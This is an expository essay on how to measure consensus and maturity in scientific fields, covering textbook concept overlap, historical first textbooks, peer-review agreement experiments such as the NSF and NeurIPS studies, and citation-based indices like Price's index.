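In 2004 the sociologists Keith and Ender looked for a core of shared concepts in 35 introductory sociology textbooks, 16 from the 1940s and 19 from the 1990s. Within each decade the main chapter headings were much the same, but the vast majority of concepts appeared in only one book, and the books shared fewer than 3% of all concepts. They thought this lack of standard material damaged sociology's credibility. Theodore Wagenaar had studied the question independently, and in *Sociology and a General Understanding of Social Life* (2004) he, Keith and Ender agreed that sociology had not given beginners a common framework.

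The 3% figure rests on a standard that is harsh when there are many books, because a single author's omission removes a concept from the core. If each author independently has a 90% chance of including an important concept, all of five authors will include it 59% of the time, but all of 35 authors will do so only 2.5% of the time.

The comparison between decades is better evidence because it applies the same method to both. Keith and Ender found that the number of concepts that appeared only once did not fall between the textbooks of the 1940s and those of the 1990s. Sociology's shared vocabulary apparently did not grow in half a century, which counts against the view that the field had low agreement only because it was young.

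Psychologists have made similar counts of their own textbooks. For *Not Quite on the Same Page*, two trained readers went through five commonly used introductory books page by page and identified 3,878 key terms.

| Number of books containing a term | Terms | Share of all terms |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2,766 | 71% |
| Two | 494 | 13% |
| Three | 263 | 7% |
| Four | 201 | 5% |
| All five | 154 | 4% |

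A student who reads only one of these books will meet a more standard vocabulary than the table suggests, because the total counts a term only once even if it appears in several books. The average book had about 1,220 key terms. About 55% of them were also in at least one of the other four books, and about one in eight were in all five.

Other studies found a similar amount of overlap. *Identifying Core Concepts in Introductory Psychology* took 5,148 terms from six textbooks and had 2,742 left after removing duplicates. If no book listed the same term twice, the average term appeared in about 31% of the books, almost the same as in the five-book study. *Using Common Core Vocabulary in Text Selection and Teaching the Introductory Course* used glossaries and a less demanding standard, and found 415 terms in more than half of the textbooks and 155 in at least 80%. Psychology has a common vocabulary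 of a few hundred terms, although very few of them are in every book. *What's Hot in Psychology Today?* (2025) noted that psychology teachers have still not settled on an official list.

None of these studies applied the same count to physics or chemistry, so they cannot show that 4% is low for a science. Physics textbooks differ too, in their examples, applications and the advanced topics at the end. Counts of terms also depend on wording. One author may write "classical conditioning" and another "Pavlovian conditioning" for the same kind of learning, and a careless count would record this as a disagreement.

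Shared terms can also hide disagreement. The sociologist Walter Wallace thought that sociology lacked accepted theories partly because sociologists define basic words such as "culture" and "status" differently. Cole replied that standard definitions would change little. Even if every textbook defined a norm as a rule that regulates social behaviour, some sociologists would still believe that norms have little influence on what people do. A better study would compare the claims textbooks make about their shared terms, but this takes much more judgement than counting glossary entries.

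### Why textbooks resemble one another

Textbook authors do not choose their material independently. A publisher that invests heavily in an unusual textbook may lose the money, so editors ask teachers which topics they want and send drafts to many reviewers. Korom reports that textbooks in economics, psychology and sociology became more alike from the late 1960s. Economists call the 1950s to the 2010s the "Samuelson Era", after Paul Samuelson's *Economics* (1948). It sold more than four million copies, and later authors took it as a model. Five similar textbooks are little better evidence of agreement than one if four of the authors copied the plan of the fifth.

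Market pressure may also explain why sociology textbooks have similar chapters but different concepts. Teachers plan their courses by chapter, and a book without the expected chapter on the family or deviance is hard to sell. Teachers are less likely to reject a book over a few unfamiliar terms in the glossary, so authors have more freedom in choosing which concepts to include.

This kind of pressure can keep material in textbooks after researchers have lost interest in it. Sociology textbooks have long organised theory around the same three schools, and critics whom Korom cites complain that these are no longer central to research. Economists have complained that most textbooks leave out newer work, such as behavioural economics, which studies how people's decisions depart from perfect rationality. In a feature by the Association for Psychological Science, the textbook author James Kalat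 remarked on the "inertia" of introductory books and said most authors feel obliged to include negative reinforcement, which strengthens a behaviour by removing something unpleasant.

The people who appear most often in textbooks may not be the most influential researchers. In economics, Korom found no relationship between the number of textbook pages that mention a scholar and the scholar's h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a person's work. The central bankers Paul Volcker and Alan Greenspan appeared on more pages than the Nobel laureates Joseph Stiglitz and Paul Krugman. Textbook authors have to interest beginners, who have heard of the Federal Reserve, as well as report research.

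*A Citation Analysis of Who's Who in Introductory Textbooks* (Griggs and Proctor, 2002) found that introductory psychology textbooks cited Sigmund Freud more than anyone else. Many of these citations may be historical or critical, so they do not show that psychologists accept his theories. Shared errors are a more serious problem. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, has described complaints that textbooks repeat popular myths and ignore modern criticism of famous studies, including the Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students played prisoners and guards. If every textbook presents such a study without the criticism, a count of shared content will include it as agreement and make the field look more mature.

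### Theories and laws

Some researchers have compared the number of theories with the number of laws in textbooks. A law here is a regularity that observers find repeatedly, while a theory is an explanation that may still have rivals, so a mature science should have few theories for each law. Roeckelein counted both in psychology textbooks spanning 112 years, expecting each to become more common and their ratio to stay about the same. The number of theories grew, but the number of laws did not increase as he had predicted, so the ratio changed.

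In *Psychology's status as a scientific discipline*, Simonton (2004) used seven signs to place psychology among the other sciences, including the ratio of theories to laws, how quickly work goes out of date, how prominent graphs are and how far peers agree in their evaluations. Combining several signs reduces the effect of an error in any one of them, provided that the errors are not all in the same direction.

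The ratio is still hard to interpret because scientists use the words "theory" and "law" inconsistently. Physicists speak of Ohm's law, though many materials do not obey it, and biologists speak of the theory of evolution, though hardly any of them doubt it. Physicists also used the word "law" more freely in earlier centuries. Relativity and quantum theory are among their most successful work since 1900, but because they are called theories, adding them to a textbook raises the ratio and makes physics look less mature. In psychology, the number of theories may be growing because researchers fail to discard the bad ones or because they study more subjects than they used to, and the ratio alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

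### First textbooks in eight cases

None of these counts includes a field that failed. The eight historical cases below are a deliberate mix of successes, failures and fields whose status people still dispute. Later researchers kept the central theory of quantum mechanics, of molecular biology and of chemistry after Antoine Lavoisier. They abandoned phrenology and the main theory of burning in earlier chemistry. Psychology, economics and sociology have lasted as disciplines, but their members still argue about fundamentals. Because the sample is not random and favours fields famous enough to have attracted historians, it can show that something is possible but not how often it happens.

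The founding date is the date of the event that people usually treat as the start of the field. The textbook is early and influential but may not be the first. The dates of agreement are approximate.

| Case | Founding date | Early textbook | When textbooks agreed, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry before Lavoisier | About 1600 | Andreas Libavius, *Alchemia* (1597) | Widely by the 1760s, on a theory of burning that chemists later gave up |
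| Chemistry after Lavoisier | 1770s | Lavoisier, *Elements of Chemistry* (1789) | About 1800 on the role of oxygen; after 1860 on atomic weights |
| Quantum mechanics | 1925–26 | Hermann Weyl, *The Theory of Groups and Quantum Mechanics* (1928) | 1930s, on the mathematics and how to use it |
| Molecular biology | 1953 | James Watson, *Molecular Biology of the Gene* (1965) | Late 1960s, on how genes specify proteins |
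| Psychology | 1879 | Wilhelm Wundt, *Principles of Physiological Psychology* (1874) | Late twentieth century on topics; still little agreement on key terms |
| Economics | 1776 | Jean-Baptiste Say, *A Treatise on Political Economy* (1803) | From the 1950s, on the plan of Samuelson's book |
| Sociology | 1830s | Lester Ward, *Dynamic Sociology* (1883) | By the 1940s on chapter headings; little agreement on concepts |
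| Phrenology | 1790s | Johann Spurzheim, *The Physiognomical System* (1815) | 1820s, on basic principles that scientists later rejected |

Some of these choices are debatable. Psychologists usually date their field from the laboratory Wundt opened in Leipzig in 1879, and his textbook was published before then. William James's *Principles of Psychology* (1890) had more influence in the United States and, as Korom notes, set out what the discipline ought to become. In economics, John Stuart Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) was a standard text for decades, so Samuelson's textbook was not the first to dominate the field.

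### How long successful fields waited

Successful fields sometimes produced textbooks very soon after a breakthrough. The first books on quantum mechanics came out two or three years after the theory, and Paul Dirac's, which physicists still consult, followed in 1930. In molecular biology, Watson's textbook came out twelve years after the discovery of the structure of DNA. Lavoisier wrote a textbook partly to win other chemists over to his system.

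The waits are much longer if we count from when people began working on the problem. Max Planck introduced the idea of energy quanta in 1900, 28 years before Weyl's book. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation used the name "molecular biology" in 1938, 27 years before Watson's book. Founding dates partly reflect hindsight, since historians date a successful field from the achievement that made it successful. We can date a field that has not yet had such an achievement only from when work began, so comparing it with the shorter waits is unfair. The age of AI alignment, for example, depends on whether we count from Wiener's warning in 1960 or from the mid-2010s.

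Like the biochemists Kuhn described, quantum physicists and molecular biologists inherited much from older fields. Weyl's readers already knew classical mechanics and much of the mathematics, and Watson's readers could learn chemistry from other books. Lavoisier could draw on almost two centuries of practical chemistry. A field that must develop its own basic methods will probably take longer, even if its approach is sound.

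Early textbooks could be useful even when they were wrong. Arnold Sommerfeld's *Atomic Structure and Spectral Lines* (1919) taught physicists an older quantum theory in which electrons moved around the nucleus in definite orbits. Within a few years, his former students Werner Heisenberg and Wolfgang Pauli had helped replace this theory. Although the book's central picture was wrong, they learned from it which problems mattered, how to calculate, and where the theory failed.

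### Textbooks without a working theory

Phrenology had textbooks about as quickly as the successful fields did. In the 1790s Franz Joseph Gall, a physician in Vienna, began lecturing on the idea that each mental faculty has its own organ in the brain. He believed that a larger organ meant a stronger faculty and that the shape of the skull revealed the size of the organs beneath. His former assistant, Spurzheim, published an account in English about twenty years later. George Combe, an Edinburgh lawyer, followed with *Essays on Phrenology* in 1819 and *A System of Phrenology* in 1825. Edinburgh had a phrenological society from 1820 and a journal of phrenology from 1823.

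These books agreed on Gall's basic principles, although Gall counted 27 faculties and Combe 35. They also taught students to practise feeling the bumps on a person's head and inferring character from them. But phrenologists had no reliable way to tell when a reading was wrong. If a cautious man had a small organ of caution, they could say another faculty made up for it. In the 1820s the physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and did not find the separate organs that phrenologists described. Most scientists had rejected phrenology by mid-century, but publishers went on selling books about it for decades.

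Someone who judged phrenology in 1830 by its textbooks, journal and learned society could have thought it more mature than psychology was in 1870. So a field can have textbooks that agree without having a working theory. It is unknown whether such fields produce agreeing textbooks as often as successful fields do. Historians remember phrenology partly because it produced so many books, and a movement that failed without producing any would be much harder to find.

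Chemistry before Lavoisier was a less complete failure. Many eighteenth-century textbooks taught that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston, whereas Lavoisier showed that they combine with oxygen. But textbooks in the same tradition, which began with Libavius, also gave working instructions for distilling liquids and preparing acids and salts. A student could follow them and get the product regardless of the author's theory of burning. A field's methods may therefore mature before its theories do, and a single overall judgment of its textbooks would hide this difference.

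### Existence, agreement and durability

The existence of textbooks shows little except that a field has students and publishers. *Introductory Texts and 'Principles'*, a list of American sociology textbooks that begins in 1883, includes at least twelve from 1935 to 1939, five of them from 1939. When several authors write new introductions in the same year, the subject may be popular, or they may all be dissatisfied with the existing books. The lack of a textbook is also weak evidence about a field's maturity, because a small field may not have enough students to pay for one.

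Agreement between textbooks is more informative, but it varies from topic to topic, so how settled a field looks depends on which topics are compared. By about 1800 most chemistry textbooks gave Lavoisier's account of burning, but chemists still disagreed about atomic weights, and therefore about the formulas of common substances. August Kekulé's 1861 textbook of organic chemistry listed 19 different formulas that chemists had proposed for acetic acid, the acid in vinegar. Chemistry was by then one of the most successful sciences.

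Material that stays in textbooks for a long time has at least had more chances to be proved wrong. Adolphe Ganot's physics textbook first appeared in France in 1851, and the physicist Albert Michelson learned from an English edition at the US Naval Academy in 1870, as Holbrow recounts. In the 1960s, physicists who wanted to reform introductory courses liked to point out that Ganot's table of contents closely resembled a current textbook's, even though physicists had discovered relativity and quantum mechanics in the meantime. The elementary physics was sound enough to keep, but the reformers had reason to complain that beginners were learning little about the physics of the previous sixty years.

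Astronomy textbooks came to resemble one another slowly. Sperling (2016), in *Introductory Astronomy Textbooks in 19th and 20th Century America*, surveyed 138 books spanning 152 years and found growing agreement about how much space each topic deserved. He also found some odd numbers in their tables of data, so textbooks can agree on what to cover and still contain poor data.

Durable textbook content is not always a good sign. Cole pointed out that a science makes progress when its members quickly agree to replace part of the core. A geology textbook that stayed the same while geologists replaced fixed continents with plate tectonics would have been worse for it. Whether a change is a good sign depends on whether authors made it because evidence had settled a question or because a topic had gone out of fashion, which can be hard to judge from outside. New editions of Samuelson's economics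 textbook, for example, added a chapter on poverty when the subject was popular and a discussion of monetarism, the theory that the supply of money largely drives prices and spending, when that was in favour. Some of these additions reflected real research as well as fashion.

Lavoisier's textbook listed oxygen and hydrogen as elements, but also light and caloric, a fluid he thought was responsible for heat. Chemists agreed about much of this list for years. Over the next century they dropped light and caloric as physicists learned more about energy, but kept oxygen and hydrogen, which continued to behave as elements in thousands of new experiments.

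## Experiments on whether reviewers agree

Researchers have studied peer review, in which specialists judge a proposal or paper, to find out how much scientists agree about work too new for textbooks. The most direct test is to give the same work to two separate groups of reviewers and compare their verdicts.

### The National Science Foundation experiment

In 1981 Stephen Cole, the sociologist Jonathan Cole and the statistician Gary Simon published a test of this kind in the journal *Science*. They used 150 proposals that the National Science Foundation (NSF) had recently decided on, 25 funded and 25 rejected in each of three fields: chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. Specialists had already rated the proposals by mail, from poor to excellent. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences sent the same proposals to new specialists, about four for each.

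The researchers ranked the 50 proposals in each field by their average rating from the original reviewers, and again by their average from the new ones. They counted a reversal whenever a proposal came in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. About 25% of proposals were reversed, compared with the 50% expected from random ratings. The researchers concluded that a proposal's fate depended about half on the proposal and its author and half on the "luck of the reviewer draw". The press put it more starkly, as in Science News' *Luck Is 50% of the Peer Review Process* (1981).

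Bias did not seem to explain the reversals. Garfield (1993) reports in *Refereeing and Peer Review. Part 4* that the Coles found an applicant's age and track record made little difference, and that reviewers from prestigious universities did not favour applicants from similar places. The Coles also tried hiding applicants' names from some reviewers, but Jonathan Cole said removing every clue to an applicant's identity made a proposal almost unreadable.

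### How reliable one reviewer is

A reversal rate depends partly on where the line between success and failure falls. The intraclass correlation avoids this by measuring the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between proposals rather than reviewers. Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, cites the figures needed to calculate it for solid-state physics, on a scale from 10 (poor) to 50 (excellent). The variance between proposals was 24.3, and the variance between reviewers of the same proposal was 48.9.

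24.3 / (24.3 + 48.9) = 0.33

About a third of the variation in individual ratings therefore came from the proposals, and two-thirds from who happened to review them.

*The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions* (Cicchetti 1993), a survey first published in 1991, gives coefficients for the original NSF reviews of 0.25 in chemical dynamics, 0.32 in solid-state physics and 0.37 in economics. Cicchetti warned against using an ordinary correlation to measure agreement, because it ignores differences in severity between reviewers. If one reviewer rates three proposals 20, 30 and 40, and another rates them 30, 40 and 50, the correlation is a perfect 1 although the two never give any proposal the same rating.

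These coefficients are for a single reviewer, as Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, make clear in their comparison of grant studies. An average of several ratings is more reliable because harsh and generous opinions partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n reviewers, where R is the reliability of one:

Reliability of the average = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

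With four reviewers and an R of 0.32, the formula gives 1.28 / 1.96, or about 0.65. It also predicts the correlation between the average ratings of two similar panels, which can be checked against the NSF experiment.

| Field | Reliability of one reviewer | Average number of reviewers | Predicted correlation between panels | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical dynamics | 0.25 | 4.84 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
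| Solid-state physics | 0.32 | 3.84 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Economics | 0.37 | 3.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The predictions are very close, so the two panels disagreed about as much as one would expect from the disagreement within the original panel. If average ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.62 implies that 29% of proposals will fall in different halves of the two rankings. Harnad made this point against the original article, arguing that the count of reversals added nothing to the correlations and only made them sound more dramatic.

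### Equal agreement in physics and economics

The economists had the highest coefficient, although the hierarchy of the sciences would predict more agreement among physicists than among economists. This is weak evidence that economists agree more, because with about 50 proposals in each field, each coefficient has a margin of error of roughly 0.15. Among the new reviewers who saw the applicants' names, the coefficients for the three fields were almost equal, at 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36.

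Stephen Cole took this as strong evidence that agreement at the research frontier is equally low in every science. In a commentary printed with Cicchetti's survey, he argued that competent reviewers disagreed because nobody yet knew which new ideas would turn out to be valuable, and that this was as true of physics as of the social sciences. He rejected bias and the peer-review system as explanations for low reliability. Researchers who looked for consensus in published papers later disputed his conclusion.

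The experiment supports a weaker claim than Cole's. It covered three specialties, including economics, the most mathematical of the social sciences, but not sociology, whose small core troubled Cole most. The margins of error are also wide enough to allow moderate differences between the fields.

A reviewer's rating of a proposal is also a poor guide to what the reviewer believes about the world. Jonathan Cole noted that reviewers had rational grounds for disagreeing, such as how much priority they gave to the subject and what they thought of the applicant's past work. Two physicists can accept the same theories and data but disagree about whether an experiment deserves funding. So a field may have a large core even though its reviewers seldom agree.

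### Harnad's objections and the restricted range

Harnad, who edited the journal in which Cicchetti's survey first appeared, doubted that the experiment had reversed any funding decisions. Half the proposals in the experiment had been funded, but in 1975 the NSF had funded only 36% to 41% of new proposals in these fields. NSF officials also read the reviewers' written comments and used their own judgment. In economics they also consulted a panel of experts, a step the experiment did not repeat. The new reviewers knew that their ratings would have no effect, and they rated proposals about 7% lower on average. The 25% figure is therefore the share of proposals that moved from one half of a ranking to the other. The share of grants that would have gone to different proposals may have been higher or lower.

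Harnad also objected to treating disagreement between reviewers as chance. Suppose an official sends a proposal to a theorist, who finds a mistake in the mathematics, and to an experimenter, who admires the apparatus. Their ratings will differ, but the official learns more from them than she would from two similar reviewers. Sending every proposal to people with the same training would raise the intraclass correlation and might well lead to worse decisions.

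Another problem is that the coefficient falls when reviewers see only a narrow range of work. If the physicists in the example above had received only strong proposals, the variance between proposals might have been 5 instead of 24.3. The coefficient would then have fallen from 0.33 to 0.09, even if the reviewers had judged as before.

This has misled people. Erosheva and colleagues discuss a mock review of 25 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had already funded. The estimated agreement between reviewers was zero, and later writers cited it as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues then analysed 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. Agreement was clearly above zero across the whole sample, but an estimate of zero became quite likely when they looked only at the best applications.

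The NSF sample included rejected proposals, so Erosheva and colleagues list its range as unrestricted. Differences in range can still distort comparisons between fields. If weak physicists seldom apply for grants and weak economists often do, physics proposals will be more alike in quality. Physicists could then share clearer standards than economists and still get the same coefficient. Cole's comparison would be safer with evidence that proposals varied equally in quality in each field, but that is hard to get without relying on reviewers.

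### Agreement on what to reject

Reviewers seem to agree more on bad work than on good work. Cicchetti divided the NSF ratings into high and low, and found more agreement on the proposals with low ratings. The pattern was similar for journal manuscripts. When one reviewer recommended acceptance, the other agreed in 44% to 66% of cases, depending on the journal. For rejection, the figures were 70% to 78%. Cicchetti acknowledged exceptions. For example, reviewers of grants for heart research appeared to agree most on the best proposals.

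Part of this difference is arithmetic. If two reviewers each rejected 70% of papers at random, the second would reject about 70% of the papers the first rejected, but accept only about 30% of those the first accepted. Reviewers can therefore agree more often on rejections even when they are no better at recognising bad work than good work.

The same caution applies to two small experiments in which researchers resubmitted old papers. Peters and Ceci sent 12 published psychology articles back to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and from obscure institutions. The journals recognised only three. For the others, 16 of the 18 referees and editors recommended rejection. In another study, new reviewers turned down seven of eight papers that a sociology journal had already rejected. But a journal that rejects 80% of submissions will probably reject most papers on a second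 attempt, whatever it decided the first time. Peters and Ceci's reviewers may also have been reacting to the changed affiliations.

In a better-controlled experiment in 1977, Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers versions of a paper with the same introduction and methods but different results. Reviewers usually recommended acceptance with moderate changes when the results supported the dominant theory, and rejection or major changes when they contradicted it. The reviewers expected to agree closely about the quality of the methods, with a coefficient of around 0.7, but the actual figure was 0.03. Reviewers may therefore judge a paper's methods partly by whether they welcome its results.

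### Journal rejection rates

Rejection rates seem to offer a simpler comparison between fields. In 1971 the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton published rates for 83 journals.

| Field | Share of manuscripts rejected |
|---|---|
| History | 90% |
| Sociology | 78% |
| Economics | 69% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 50% |
| Chemistry | 31% |
| Biology | 29% |
| Physics | 24% |

One explanation is that physicists share clear standards, so they know what a journal will accept and rarely submit anything else. Historians and sociologists know less about what referees want, and referees who disagree will find more reasons to refuse a paper. Mathematics fits this explanation badly, because mathematicians can check one another's proofs but their journals rejected twice as many papers as physics journals did.

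Another explanation is that some journals reject more papers because they have less space. Lowell Hargens tested this by following 30 journals over time, and reported in 1988 that their rejection rates stayed much the same when the number of submissions changed. If space were the cause, the rates should have risen with submissions. Hargens concluded that differences in consensus were a better explanation.

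Cole disagreed in his commentary on Cicchetti's survey, attributing the differences in rejection rates to journal space, to how widely a field's papers are scattered among journals, and above all to custom. He said physicists would rather publish some poor papers than lose a good one, and sociologists have the opposite preference. In support, he mentioned that most articles in physics journals attract few or no citations, and that physicists interviewed in England thought most of the papers they read were poor or insignificant. If so, the rejection rate in physics would be low because editors are tolerant, and readers would sort the good papers from the poor ones after publication.

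Hargens's finding does not settle the matter, since a stable custom would produce stable rejection rates just as a stable level of consensus would. Rejection rates are also a poor measure of consensus, because two referees could agree about every paper at a journal that accepts 10% of them or at one that accepts 90%. Direct evidence on how often referees agree would be more useful. Cole cited a remark by the editors of *Physical Review Letters* that the two referees agreed on acceptance or rejection for only 10% to 15% of submissions. If referees had only those two choices and decided by coin toss, they would agree about half the time, so the editors were probably counting only clear verdicts with no request for changes.

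### Two committees for the same papers

Machine-learning researchers have run the largest experiments of this kind. They publish much of their best work at conferences, which review full papers as journals do. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, one of the main conferences, sent about 10% of its 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for the 166 papers that completed the process. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, but they disagreed on the other 43. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

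By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become more arbitrary. The new chairs repeated the test with 882 papers and found almost the same result as before (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*).

| Experiment | Items judged twice | Split decisions | Expected from random decisions | Correlation between average ratings |
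|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 1981 | 150 | 25% | 50% | 0.60 to 0.66 |
| NeurIPS, 2014 | 166 | 26% | 38% | 0.55 |
| NeurIPS, 2021 | 882 | 23% | 35% | 0.59 |

The NeurIPS committees beat chance by less than the NSF reviewers did, although their ratings correlated almost as well. They were choosing roughly the top quarter of papers rather than the top half, and a stricter cut-off makes it harder to agree on the winners. Agreement was even worse at the very top. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers to highlight at the conference and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists.

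Beygelzimer and colleagues asked committee members about the papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, members said the paper was borderline. In 45% they preferred their own committee's decision, and in 7% the other committee's. Sometimes one committee had found a faulty proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Such cases reflect how carefully people read a paper, not whether the field shares standards. The experiment may also have slightly exaggerated disagreement, because some authors replied only to the more favourable set of reviews.

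These results also give an estimate of about 0.29 for the reliability of one machine-learning reviewer, using the Spearman-Brown formula and the correlation of 0.55 that Cortes and Lawrence observed between the averages of two panels of three reviewers. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, made the same calculation for 2021 and got 0.26 to 0.32, depending on how many reviewers each paper had. Cortes and Lawrence themselves estimated about 0.5, by separating each score into a part that all reviewers shared and a part peculiar to one reviewer, but a reliability of 0.5 would make the panel averages correlate at 0.75. Their estimate is likely higher because reviewers of the same paper influence one another in discussion, so that their shared opinion looks like the paper's quality.

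Machine-learning reviewers are thus about as reliable as the NSF's reviewers in physics and economics were, which fits Cole's view of the frontier. Machine learning advanced enormously between 2014 and 2021, but agreement between committees did not visibly rise. Low agreement among reviewers is therefore weak evidence that a field is immature, and researchers in a young field should not expect reviewers to agree more as the field progresses.

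Seven years after the 2014 reviews, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant relationship between the scores of accepted papers and how often other researchers had cited them. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. The accepted papers all came from the top quarter, and this narrower range of scores probably explains some of the difference between accepted and rejected papers.

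NeurIPS has not repeated the two-committee test since 2021. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) counts only the two experiments, although submissions reached 30,709 in 2026. Huang tried to make up for the lack of newer tests by building a statistical model from the public reviews of ICLR, another large conference, between 2017 and 2025. The model estimated that a second committee would change 20% to 25% of decisions, with no reliable trend while submissions grew 24-fold. It probably somewhat overstates how consistent reviewers are. For NeurIPS in 2021, excluding withdrawn papers, it predicted that the committees would split on 21.9% of papers, but they actually split on 26.6%.

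The newest experiments concern AI assistance. In 2026, NeurIPS designed one that randomly gives some reviewers access to a language model. ICML, another large conference, banned language models for some reviewers and allowed others limited use. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, found almost no difference in the share of papers accepted, 27.0% under one rule and 26.5% under the other. But 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered a survey admitted to using a language model anyway. If reviewers on separate committees consult the same model, their verdicts may become more alike even if the researchers themselves agree no more than before. A future two-committee test would have to record who used which model for its results to be comparable with those of 2014 and 2021.

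## Measures of consensus taken from published papers

Experiments with reviewers take months to organise and cover only a few fields. Published papers exist for every field and go back decades, so many researchers have looked for signs of agreement in what scientists cite and how they write.

### Price's index and fast-growing fields

In 1970 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed judging how hard a science is by the share of its references that are less than five years old. He thought researchers in harder sciences absorb new findings faster, so they mostly build on recent work. In *Using the archive*, Cozzens (1985) notes that Price was thinking of small groups of scientists with a common focus, and argues that later research supported him.

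Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Lorraine Dietrich objected that a fast-growing literature raises the index whether or not researchers agree. If a field publishes twice as many papers now as it did five years ago, a larger share of the papers available to cite is new. Their chapter appeared in *Toward a Metric of Science*, in which Elkana, Lederberg and colleagues published the papers from a 1974 conference.

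Suppose that authors choose their references at random from everything their field has published. For a field that is T years old and whose yearly output grows at a rate g, the expected index is:

(1 − (1 + g)^−5) / (1 − (1 + g)^−T)

With no growth, this is simply 5/T.

| Yearly growth in papers | Field 10 years old | Field 50 years old |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 62% | 38% |
| 30% | 79% | 73% |

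The researchers in these imaginary fields all choose references in the same way, so the differences don't measure agreement. A young field that is growing quickly, as AI alignment has been, will score high even if its members agree on very little.

Over long periods, real citations show a similar effect, even though authors do not cite at random. Larivière, Archambault and Gingras (2007), in *Long-term variations in the aging of scientific literature*, tracked the age of references in the natural sciences, engineering and medicine from 1900 to 2004. During both world wars, scientists published less and the average age of their references rose. In the natural sciences and engineering, the median age rose from about 4.5 years in 1955 to more than 7 in 2004, as growth in the number of papers slowed. By Price's standard, these sciences would have become softer over that half century, which is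 hard to believe. Egghe (2010) proved that Price's index falls over time even if a literature keeps growing exponentially, as it does in the 10% row of the table.

The same thing happened in history. *A diachronic study of historiography* (2018) used a version of the index that counts references up to ten years old. Social and economic history scored high from the 1950s to the 1970s, but their scores then fell quickly as the two specialties accumulated a larger and older literature. Their early scores were probably high because there was little older work to cite.

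*How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior* (2012) proposes a modified index, the share of references under ten years old that are also under five. If citation were random, every field would have the score in the table's ten-year column, whatever the field's age. The modified index therefore removes the effect of a field's age but not of its growth.

The review *Science of science* (2022) points out that growth is not the only influence on the age of references. Some of the others also have little to do with agreement. *A citation-based cross-disciplinary study on literature aging* (Zhang and Glänzel, 2017) calculated Price's index for 15 fields in 1992 and 2014. Mathematics had the lowest score in both years, at 29% and 24%, although mathematicians rarely disagree about whether a proof is correct. Theorems stay true, so mathematicians have good reason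 to cite old ones. In 1992 the group of fields that includes economics and politics scored 37%, slightly above chemistry at 35%.

### Graphs and the length of texts

In 1984 the statistician William Cleveland measured how much of the page area in scientific journals graphs took up. Laurence Smith and colleagues returned to this measure in 2000 and argued that graphs condense agreed knowledge. For example, a graph of a gas's pressure against its temperature is useful only to readers who accept how the experimenter measured both.

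Other researchers, including Jeffrey Pfeffer, used the length of doctoral dissertations and their abstracts, since Kuhn had linked shared foundations with shorter texts. In *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016) regard graph area and length as the most successful of the older measures, and report that ranking disciplines by dissertation length comes close to the usual order from hard to soft. They also warn that online publishing may make both measures obsolete, because authors have fewer limits on space and journals often link to figures instead of printing them. Software has also made graphs much easier to draw since 1984, so researchers may now use more of them without agreeing more.

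### The traits of 29,000 papers

Most studies of this kind compared one or two natural sciences with one or two social sciences. In 2013 Fanelli and Glänzel covered 12 disciplines, from mathematics and space science to economics and the humanities. They collected 28,893 papers published in January 2012 or in a journal's first issue of that year, and measured traits that earlier writers had linked to agreement.

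| Trait | Expected in fields with more agreement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | More | Teams need shared aims and methods |
| Length | Shorter | There is less background to explain and defend |
| Number of references | Fewer | Fewer claims need support |
| Books among the references | Fewer | Questions are simple enough for articles |
| Age of references | Lower | Disputes end sooner, so work builds on recent results |
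| Variety of sources cited | Less | Researchers concentrate on fewer topics |
| Words in the title per page | More | Papers address clearly defined questions |
| Use of "I" and "we" | Less | Authors make universal claims and appeal less to opinion |
| References shared with other papers | Many, with few papers | Studies cluster around separate problems |

Fanelli and Glänzel found that biology fell between the physical and the social sciences on nearly every trait, as it should if the hierarchy of the sciences is real. If the only real division were between the study of nature and the study of human beings, biology should have resembled physics. Molecular biology and biochemistry were also closer to physics than ecology, botany and zoology were.

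Some results did not fit the predicted pattern. Papers in molecular biology and biochemistry had the most authors on average, although the largest teams were in the physical sciences. Biologists used "we" about as often as social scientists did. When Fanelli and Glänzel put all the traits into one statistical model, the trend in the number of references was the opposite of what they had predicted. Some individual disciplines also departed from the pattern. Measured by the references their papers shared, psychology and psychiatry looked less coherent than economics and business.

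Price's index was among the weakest predictors of a paper's place in the hierarchy. The strongest was the share of books among the references, whose estimated effect was 121 times its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. The estimated effect of Price's index was 14 times its standard error, and less than 3 times when the model included mathematics and the humanities. In an earlier study, *A Bibliometric Test of the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Fanelli and Glänzel had found the index to be one of the strongest predictors in a preliminary sample of 1,200 papers. Because its importance changed this much between two studies by the same people, Price's index is a poor basis for judging a single field.

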